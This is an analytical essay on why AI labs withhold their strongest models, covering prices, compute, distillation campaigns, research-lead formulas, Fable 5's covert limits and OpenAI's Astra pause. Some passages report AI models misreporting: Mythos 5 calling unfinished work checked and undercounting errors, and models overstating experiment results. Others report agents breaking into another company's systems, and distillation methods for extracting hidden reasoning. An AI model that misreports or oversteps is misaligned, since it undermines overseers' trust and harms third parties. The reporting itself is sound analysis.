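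Commitments to existing customers can also delay a release. A lab that has sold annual contracts can't give the chips serving those customers to higher bidders, and if its service gets worse, some customers will leave. After the outages of that spring, Anthropic had good reason to worry about this. But the problem lasts only until new chips arrive or the contracts run out.

The value of internal use could last longer, but a lab could still treat that value as a minimum price and sell its strongest model to anyone who would pay more. It might withhold the model anyway if it expected very few buyers, because each release has fixed costs, such as building safeguards, supporting customers and setting up the model on several cloud platforms. It might also fear that competitors would copy the model, but that risk isn't a cost of serving it.

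Fixed costs matter most when a new model is only slightly better than the one on sale. Anthropic's Model 2 may be an example, since the company rated it only slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. If Model 2 is also much more expensive to run, few customers would choose it. This is a guess, because Anthropic hasn't published the running cost and didn't give cost as its reason for withholding the model.

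### Falling prices and new chips

Anthropic's prices for its top models have fallen considerably since April.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | Who could buy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | $25 | $125 | Vetted organisations |
| Mythos 5 | June | $10 | $50 | Vetted organisations |
| Fable 5 | June | $10 | $50 | The public |
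| Fable 5.1 | By 1 September | $10 | $50 | The public |
| Fable 5.2 | November | $8 | $40 | The public |

Prices fell further for customers who run agents than the table shows. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that with Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the basic price but charged 75% less for text the model had already processed. Agents reread the same text many times, so customers who run them benefit most from the discount.

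The price of this level of ability fell by 60% in the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. The newer model may need less compute, or Anthropic may have found more suitable chips. The April price may also have been far above the cost of serving, perhaps to keep partners with free credits from wasting scarce capacity. In any of these cases, cost could explain a delay until June but not a decision to keep Mythos-level ability internal permanently.

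The June price also differs from the worked example. Anthropic expected very high demand and was short of chips, so it could have kept the price high enough to hold demand to its capacity. Instead it cut the price and rationed subscribers, presumably because it wanted to win and keep customers, not just earn the most from each chip.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the amount of agent work the world's AI chips can do grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. At the faster rate, capacity for agent work would grow fivefold in about thirteen months. A lab with a constant share of that capacity could then switch to a model that needs five times as much of it per answer and still give as many answers as it does now. However, Epoch expects the growth to slow.

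Demand has been growing even faster. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5-fold, from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to You and Bye. At Li's growth rate, capacity would grow only about 2.8-fold in those eight months. The two labs can make up some of the difference by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, much of which is still outside the top labs, according to Epoch AI. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing as showing roughly $800 billion in compute commitments, and he expects the company to need more.

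The policy analyst Anton Leicht, quoted by Second Thoughts, warned in the spring that greater efficiency would make Mythos-level ability cheap but would not make "Mythos 2" cheaper than Mythos. Mythos 5, however, cost 60% less than Mythos Preview. Leicht could still be right about a later, much larger model. But a lab could sell that model by the token at launch and give subscribers access later, as Anthropic planned to do with Fable 5.

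## Does fear of copying by competitors justify withholding?

When a lab sells access to its strongest model by the token, competitors can pose as ordinary customers and distil it. If distillation is quick and cheap, the lab pays for the research and its rivals undercut its prices a few months later, so the lab might prefer not to sell the model at all.

### How a rival distils a model

To copy a model, a rival first needs access to it. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese labs go through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic bans an account, the reseller opens another.

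Next the rival picks an ability it wants, such as using software tools to write code, and writes prompts that exercise it. Each prompt can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

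The rival then collects the answers and keeps the useful ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B.

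The rival trains its own model, the "student", on prompts paired with answers from the stronger model, the "teacher". At each point in an answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student's weights to raise the probability *p* of the token the teacher wrote (formally, it minimises the sum of −log *p* over all the tokens). After enough examples, the student writes answers similar to the teacher's, even to questions it wasn't trained on.

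Competitors can also use a lab's model to grade their own models' answers. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria. A lab can use such grades for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training favours the ones that score well.

Finally, the rival tests the student on questions it left out of the training data and collects more answers where the student is still weak.

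### Which abilities pass over

Distillation transfers mathematical reasoning well, even to very small models. DeepSeek showed this in January 2025, when it distilled its reasoning model, R1, into several smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH and 71.5% on GPQA. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters came fairly close, at 94.3% and 62.1%. One with 1.5 billion scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing gives 25%.

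Distillation seems to transfer knowledge less well, probably because a small model can't store as many facts. Epoch notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recall. It also warns that distilled models may do better on well-known tests than in general use.

Agents that must work in many different environments are also harder to copy, because they typically need large-scale reinforcement learning. A rival still has to build practice environments and pay for the computing. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could also pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which a rival can't buy through an API.

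Epoch's rough guess is that distillation lets a lab come close to the broad ability of frontier models with several times less compute, but the evidence is thin. The open model Olmo 3 beat others of its size with a sixth as much training data, but distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch treats a sixfold saving as an upper limit. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.AI) combined. Distillation could make up for some of that disadvantage, but probably not all of it.

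### The accusations of 2026

Taipei Times (2026) reported that on 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on China accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work. In the memo, quoted by The News, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

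Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of "industrial-scale campaigns" against Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it traced the accounts through internet addresses and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If so, MiniMax clearly thought the newest model was more useful to train on than the one before it.

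Anthropic published its conclusions but not the logs behind them, and it has an interest in the matter. It argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for export controls on chips, and Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that in July the company called for tighter ones. But other companies have made similar complaints. In written testimony for a House hearing in April, Yusuf Mahmood listed Google and xAI among them.

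Just Security concluded that China's efficiency gains clearly "did not rest on engineering alone". Anthropic's own figures support this only weakly in DeepSeek's case. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would total about 1.2 billion tokens, while Epoch estimates that around 4 billion are needed to distil R1. However, DeepSeek may have taken much more from OpenAI, and a few thousand good answers can help a model with a narrow skill.

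In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, named China in a memo about foreign distillation campaigns, according to ASIS International. At meetings in Chengdu in July, US officials warned Chinese regulators that some of this distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

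The government's concern is military as well as commercial. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models (AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026)).

In September Anthropic linked more than 23 million further exchanges to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users connected with Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). By mid-October the US had still not put the Chinese labs on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires data centres abroad to get a licence before supplying Chinese companies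 with large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips. The rule limits training in general but does not directly address copying.

### How much does copying speed rivals up?

Most of the accused labs publish their models' weights, so the lag of open-weight models roughly measures how far behind these labs are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the release date of each open model with that of the first public closed model with the same score on an index from Artificial Analysis.

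| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, US | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 175 |

On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, about three months (93 days) behind the frontier. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months in October. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

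Some of the cybersecurity lag may soon be deliberate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. That can't explain Epoch's October figure, though, because it came from Z.AI's GLM-5.3.

The table gives little support for treating a three-month lag as proof of copying. Meta, which has huge data centres of its own, was only 71 days behind in 2024, while Amazon, which has even more computing capacity, was 175 days behind. Lags evidently vary a good deal for reasons unrelated to distillation, including when labs choose to release their models.

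The timing of Kimi K3.1 Pro also makes it unlikely that Moonshot simply copied Claude Fable 5.1, the model it matched. Claude Fable 5.1 came out around 1 September, and Moonshot was selling Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API by 23 October, which left only about 52 days to collect answers, train on them and test the result. Moonshot may have learned a lot from earlier Claude models, but it attributes the improvement to much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

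Nobody has measured how far Chinese models would have lagged American ones without copying. Epoch put the average lag across all subjects at about three months in October 2025 and four months since January 2026, so it didn't shrink as the alleged copying grew. But American labs were also adding compute, and without distillation the gap might have widened much more. According to AsiaOne, a US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

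The most direct evidence comes from this autumn, when OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy. Z.AI missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter blamed the new safeguards in part, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed that company's work too. Both accounts are anonymous, and large models often run late, but the accounts suggest that access to American models saves Chinese labs some time.

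Constantin reports that Moonshot responded by distilling Google and Meta models instead. So a lab may gain little by withholding its best model if another company sells one that is almost as good.

Withholding would also make the lag harder to interpret. Raschka compares open models only with labs' public models and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If labs held back their best models for longer, open models would appear to be catching up even if they were improving no faster.

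### Defences short of withholding

Labs can hide a model's reasoning and show customers only the answer or a summary. This deprives competitors of some of the best training material, since a model learns more from worked steps than from an answer alone. Anthropic says that DeepSeek tried to recover the steps by asking Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning as well. In October Anthropic added a "preserved thinking" feature that, according to Zhou, stops users from editing the conversation history to extract reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest customers to check how the model reached its answer.

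Regional limits and account checks make access harder. Anthropic's ban on sales to China forced Chinese labs to use resellers and false accounts, but it didn't keep them out. After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people had abused most often.

Labs can also monitor usage for the repetitive patterns that distillation produces, and share what they find with each other and with cloud companies. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, though only after millions of exchanges. The larger figure for Moonshot in September could mean that these defences were failing, or that Anthropic had got better at detecting distillation.

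Contract terms are probably the weakest defence. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, but distillation itself isn't illegal, and it is hard to sue a foreign lab that signed up under false names. The terms at least give a lab clear grounds to close an account.

Fable 5's switch to the older Opus 4.8 combines monitoring with a mild form of withholding. A rival that triggers the switch gets a weaker model's answers to train on, while other customers keep the full model.

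Withholding works better than any of these because outsiders can't query the model. But if the lab distils it into a cheaper public model, rivals may still copy some of its abilities by distilling the public one.

### What a few months are worth

Withholding a model doesn't keep the ideas behind it secret. Researchers change jobs, talk to each other and publish, and different labs often work on the same problem. Epoch gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months, some with much less compute.

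Just knowing that something is possible can help rivals. DeepSeek couldn't query OpenAI's unreleased olympiad model, yet it had its own gold-level system about four months later.

A lab can reply that a few months are worth a lot of money. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's model costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and scores 55 on Artificial Analysis' index, against 58 for Opus. Labs will find it harder to charge a premium once customers can buy a model nearly as good for half the price. Anthropic's sales averaged about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026, so even a small effect on prices matters.

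The risk of copying is real, but it is mainly a reason to slow copying down while the model is on sale. Suppose a lab earns an extra $100 million a month until a rival sells an equally good model. Suppose also that rivals would need seven months from the day the lab finishes the model to match it by themselves, but only four months from its release if they can distil it.

| The lab's choice | Months alone at the top | Extra income |
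|---|---|---|
| Release at once, without defences | 0 to 4 | $400 million |
| Release at once, with defences that slow copying by a month | 0 to 5 | $500 million |
| Withhold for three months, then release | 3 to 7 | $400 million, but later |
| Withhold for five months, then release | 5 to 7 | $200 million |
| Never release | None | Nothing |

If the lab withholds the model for *w* months, it has the market to itself for 4 months or 7 − *w* months, whichever is shorter. Waiting longer never increases that time. These numbers are invented, but the result holds for any other numbers as long as rivals keep making progress while the lab waits.

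The example leaves out the lab's older models. If rivals could train on the new model and use the result to undercut the old ones, an early release would cost the lab some of its existing income. The example also ignores the value of using the model inside the lab and of denying rivals a better research assistant, and these could change the answer. But if the lab only wants to protect its prices, it should usually sell the model with good defences, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or sell it only to vetted customers.

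## How much is a lead in AI research worth?

A rival that buys access to a lab's model can use it for research as well as copy it. A model that writes training code, plans experiments and finds bugs speeds up the rival's research along with the lab's own. If the lab keeps the model internal, only its own staff get that help.

Labs expect rivals to use their models this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) named other frontier AI developers among the likely users of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's staff had used first.

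The gains may also compound. A lab that finishes its next model sooner can use that model to build the one after it, while its rivals are still working with older tools. If a few months' advantage keeps growing, it could be worth more to a lab than the sales it gives up by not releasing its model.

### A formula for the lead

Take a research speed of 1 to be the pace that researchers would manage without AI help. At a speed of 1.5, a lab makes eighteen months of ordinary progress in a year. If we measure the lead in months of ordinary progress, then:

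*lead after T months = starting lead + (own speed − rival's speed) × T*

Suppose a lab starts 3 months ahead and its best model gives it a speed of 1.5. If it withholds the model, its rival has to use a weaker one and works at a speed of 1.2. After 12 months the lead is 3 + (1.5 − 1.2) × 12 = 6.6 months. If the lab releases the model and the rival's speed also rises to 1.5, the lead stays at 3 months, which is 3.6 months less than if the lab had withheld it.

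A lab's staff can use its model whether or not customers can, so the lab gains from withholding it only as much as a release would have helped a rival. If the rival already has an equally good model, withholding to slow the rival isn't worthwhile, even if the model doubles the lab's own research speed.

| The lab's choice | Rival's own model | Rival's speed | Lead after 12 months | Gain from withholding |
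|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Much weaker | 1.2 | 6.6 months | 3.6 months |
| Withhold | Slightly weaker | 1.45 | 3.6 months | 0.6 months |
| Withhold | Equally good | 1.5 | 3 months | None |
| Release | Any of these | 1.5 | 3 months | – |

A rival doesn't need to build its own model, since it may be able to buy one nearly as good from a third company.

A short delay also adds little to the lead. With a speed difference of 0.3, a 105-day delay like Mythos Preview's adds about one month.

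The lead is somewhat different in calendar time. A rival working at 1.2 times the ordinary pace needs five and a half months to make 6.6 months of ordinary progress, while a rival working at 1.5 times that pace makes 3 months of ordinary progress in two. So in the first example, withholding the model nearly triples the time the rival needs to reach the lab's current position, from two months to five and a half.

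The formula leaves out compounding because it keeps both speeds constant. If each month of lead instead added 0.1 to the lab's speed advantage over its rival, the advantage would still start at 0.3, but the lead would grow by a tenth each month and reach 9.4 months after a year instead of 6.6.

But rivals also learn from the leader, which can shrink its lead. In its August 2026 Risk Report, as Mowshowitz summarises it, Anthropic listed several ways its work speeds up other developers. They distil its models and use Claude in their own AI development, its research ideas spread, and its success attracts investment to the whole field. Withholding a model doesn't stop the ideas or the investment from spreading. Mowshowitz adds that companies push harder when they are behind, and he thinks this has had a large effect on OpenAI. If so, a lab that reveals a strong internal model may spur its rivals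 on even if it doesn't sell them access.

The value of a month's lead depends on how fast the whole field is moving. In the most extreme case Anthropic considers, automated AI research speeds up its own progress and produces an effective scale-up of between a thousandfold and ten-billion-fold within a year, which is roughly the improvement a lab would otherwise get from using that many times more compute. If the improvement came at a steady rate, a lab three months ahead would have a roughly 6-fold to 300-fold advantage. Nothing measured so far is close to this, but a lab that thinks it possible has a reason to value even a small lead very highly.

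### How much AI speeds up research today

Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe AI had doubled the speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This puts Anthropic's speed in the formula between 1 and 2, so the 1.5 in the example is a reasonable guess. The company watches for a doubling because its safety rules treat that as an early warning of much faster progress.

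Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reported that by June, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. The company's speed can still be below 2, because the work that AI doesn't speed up soon becomes the bottleneck. Suppose AI does half of a researcher's job five times as fast and doesn't help with the other half. A ten-day project then takes six days, which is a speed of about 1.7. Even if AI did its half instantly, the speed would only be 2.

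Getting more work done also doesn't speed up progress by the same factor. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's risk thresholds, the company estimates that making its staff about four times as productive would less than double the rate of progress, because of diminishing returns. Tadepalli's model of software progress gives a slightly higher estimate. With compute held fixed, four times the labour makes progress 2.1 times as fast, and twice the labour makes it about 1.5 times as fast.

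In its June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up engineering much more than research judgement. In one of its tests, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos 5 made the training 70 times as fast on average, and Anthropic equates a fourfold speedup with four to eight hours of human work. Few research problems have such a clear score to improve, which helps explain why a 70-fold gain on one task can coincide with an overall speedup of less than twofold.

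The same test gives a rough idea of how much better a withheld model was than what a rival could buy. Mythos Preview achieved a 61-fold speed-up, compared with 51-fold for Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale that spring. So on this task Anthropic's staff had an advantage of about a fifth over anyone with an ordinary account. The test's results aren't very consistent, though. The newer Opus 4.8 achieved only a 33-fold speed-up, mainly because it tended to stop after one round of improvements.

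Staff also lose time checking the AI's work. Anthropic used Claude to look for mistakes in 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5. In 41 of them, Mythos 5 had stated a guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. In one case, it reported that a software release it was monitoring was healthy, and after the problem came to light, it undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. These percentages are small, but engineers have to check many correct answers because they don't know which ones are wrong.

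METR tested an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, but on a more open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

Anthropic has also looked for signs of compounding. If Mythos Preview had greatly sped up the development of its successor, Mythos 5 should have been further above the company's long-run trend in ability than Mythos Preview was. It was above the trend by about the same amount, which Anthropic took as evidence against compounding. In September, the company again described the latest model's effect on its research as in line with current trends.

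This is fairly weak evidence. Anthropic announced the two models only two months apart, which gave the first little time to affect the second. Also, if research is getting harder, progress might have slowed down without AI, in which case a straight trend line would mean that AI was already making up the difference. Mowshowitz raises this possibility, though he suspects it isn't enough to explain how straight the line is.

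Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's estimate because it relies partly on internal measures of research speed, which the company keeps largely private for competitive reasons. Anthropic has also become less sure of the estimate. Axios quotes the August report as saying that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Mythos 5 had already beaten top human performance on all but one of the older tasks.

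### Model 2's advantage

In CoBench, a newer Anthropic test, a model has to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. It thinks a model that scored 85% might be able to replace its research staff completely. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, so Model 2 closed more than a third of the gap between Mythos 5 and the 85% mark.

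Mowshowitz calls Model 2's score remarkably high, and the score is the best published evidence that a lab's staff have had a better research tool than their rivals could buy. But it's hard to estimate from the score how much the model speeds up research. Finding the cause of a known problem is only part of research, and a model could be good at it without being able to decide which problems are worth working on. The comparison between models is also a little odd, because Mythos Preview beat the newer Mythos 5 even though the problems it solved reliably were left out, which should have lowered its score relative to the others.

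Anthropic hasn't said that it is withholding Model 2 to protect a research lead, but the formula gives a rough idea of the possible gain. Suppose access to Model 2 would have raised a rival's speed from 1.4 to 1.5. If public models took six months to catch up with Model 2, withholding it gained Anthropic 0.6 months. If the rival had an equally good model of its own, Anthropic gained nothing. OpenAI, for example, was preparing Astra at the time and could presumably use it internally while delaying its release.

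### Can AI choose and invent as well as build?

Three studies from the second half of 2026 tested AI on the parts of research where Anthropic had found it weaker, and their results support different conclusions.

The most favourable result comes from *TasteVal*, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions, so the test measured judgement separately from programming. Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 human experts attempt the tasks, and Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task.

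Compute is scarce, so better experiments are worth a lot to a lab. If being 2.3 times as efficient is like having 2.3 times the compute, Tadepalli's model gives a speedup of about 1.45 times. A lab would get that much only if Claude chose all the lab's experiments and the lab's own researchers were no better than the recruited experts. Lab staff may well be better, since they know their own systems.

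Jaffe and Sherburn also found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, a lab whose best model is three months ahead of its rival's can choose experiments twice as efficiently, which in Tadepalli's model makes its progress about 37% faster. Of the measurements, this one most strongly supports withholding a model even briefly. But that support depends on the rival having no newer model, and Opus 5.5 itself is on general sale.

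Epoch AI reported much weaker results that same month in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After spending thousands of dollars on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

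For work of this kind, the speed multiplier from AI is still close to 1. A lab that used either of the first two models to develop its next new training method would hardly move faster than a lab without AI, and selling the models to a rival would hardly help the rival.

In July, Kirgis and colleagues tried something closer to an ordinary research project in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions whose answers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have learned them in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Two projects are a very small sample, but the outcome fits Anthropic's own account. The agents saved engineering time, and how much that speeds up progress depends on whether people have to redo the research.

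These results don't necessarily conflict. Choosing efficient experiments for a given question is different from coming up with a new method, and *TasteVal* tested a newer model than Kirgis and colleagues could have used. Together, the results suggest that a speed between 1 and 2 is still about right for a lab with good AI, though that speed may be rising quickly.

They are less informative about the difference between two labs' speeds, which the formula uses. Rivals can buy Opus 5.5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so any help from those models is available to everyone. An advantage has to come from a model that rivals can't get, better use of the same model, or more compute to run the experiments it suggests.

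### Selling the model but limiting AI research

A lab can also sell a model and try to keep its research lead by restricting what customers use the model for. Anthropic did this when it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The company was unsure how dangerous it would be to speed up less careful developers, but it wanted to enforce its existing ban on using Claude to build competing models.

A program called a classifier looked for requests about frontier AI development, such as how to spread training across many chips. Anthropic meant to allow most AI research and estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). That figure doesn't measure how much the limits would slow rival labs, whose engineers probably account for very little of Anthropic's traffic.

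Users could see when Fable 5 switched to an older model for cybersecurity or biology requests. For requests about frontier AI development, Anthropic instead made the model less useful without telling users. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the passage about this, which lists three possible methods. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt before the model received it. It could use steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which is extra training that changes or adds only a small number of weights.

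Anthropic disclosed all this in one paragraph of a 319-page document. Researchers and developers found it within hours.

Most of the anger was about the secrecy. A customer who gets a deliberately weak answer instead of a refusal may trust it and waste money on a bad experiment rather than go elsewhere. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, said it was "appalling" to lose access to leading models in such an underhand way. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, complained that Fable could "secretly degrade its IQ" without the average engineer noticing, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research*. Secrecy has a practical use, since a rival that sees a refusal can reword its request and try again. But it also leaves honest researchers unsure whether a poor answer is the model's best.

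Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that a lab can train a model to behave one way and then change its behaviour while it is running. So even if a lab publishes a description of how it trains a model to act, customers can't be sure the model they use will act that way. Forethought wants labs to take guarantees about the running model as seriously as they take those descriptions.

Other critics objected to the limits themselves. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while obstructing everyone else who tried. In the formula, the limits reduce only the rival's speed. They make the world safer only if Anthropic is more careful with powerful AI than the companies it slows down, which its critics doubt. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the policy greatly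 strengthened the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried that concentrating these abilities in a few companies would slow science down, because scientists in other fields, such as cancer and Alzheimer's research, increasingly build AI models too. Anthropic had aimed the limits narrowly at frontier language models, so they should not have affected most medical research. But SemiAnalysis said the filters were already catching ordinary work on running models efficiently.

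Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours of the launch, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company apologised, and a spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. Its apps now sent such requests from Fable to Opus 4.8 and showed the user which model had answered. The API blocked the requests by default and gave a reason, but developers could choose to have an older model answer instead. Anthropic warned that the classifiers might block more harmless requests while it refined them.

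The reversal made the limits visible but kept them in place. Willison (2026) welcomed the change and said it would be much better to drop these refusals altogether.

The limits probably do not protect much of a lead. Suppose they remove a third of the help a rival would get from the model, so the rival's speed rises from 1.2 to 1.4 instead of 1.5. After 12 months, Anthropic's lead would be 4.2 months, compared with 3 months if it sold the model without limits and 6.6 months if it withheld the model. The limits may do less than that in practice, because AI helps most with engineering and a rival's staff can still use Fable for most ordinary programming. They can also use another company's model for the blocked requests.

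Still, limits of this kind cost a lab much less than withholding the model. Anthropic can sell it to nearly all its customers and lose little of the revenue they bring in, so even an extra month's lead might be worth having.

Some press reports said that the limits on AI research also applied to Mythos 5, but the revised system card describes them as safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic may have dropped the limits by Fable 5.2, or it may have kept them without drawing attention to them. The summary of the Fable 5.1 system card, released in September, gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted fields and doesn't mention AI research. Anthropic's November announcement of Fable 5.2 also describes safeguards for the same two fields. If the switch to an older model is still visible, any engineer can find out whether the limits remain by asking Fable 5.2 for help with a large pretraining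 run.

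## When do danger and government orders keep a model inside?

When labs withhold a model, they usually cite danger and seldom admit to protecting a research lead. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says an advanced model could do serious harm if malicious people misused it or if it took harmful actions that nobody authorised.

Keeping a model internal protects much better against misuse than against harm the model itself might cause. A lab can limit misuse by choosing who gets access, while its own staff keep using the model. Shutting out customers only partly addresses the second risk. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that staff often use versions with fewer safeguards, and that an internal system may be able to change company code or start training runs. A lab worried about this risk should therefore restrict its employees' use of the model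 too.

### OpenAI slows down Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. The term comes from its Preparedness Framework, voluntary rules it first published in December 2023. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High level.

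Without waiting to be sure, OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It had already paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved in that incident.

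The restrictions delayed work and required more compute. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported on 18 August that many Astra workloads were still paused and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it covered. If the monitors flagged a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

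OpenAI may have been the first frontier lab to commit to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. In August, a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

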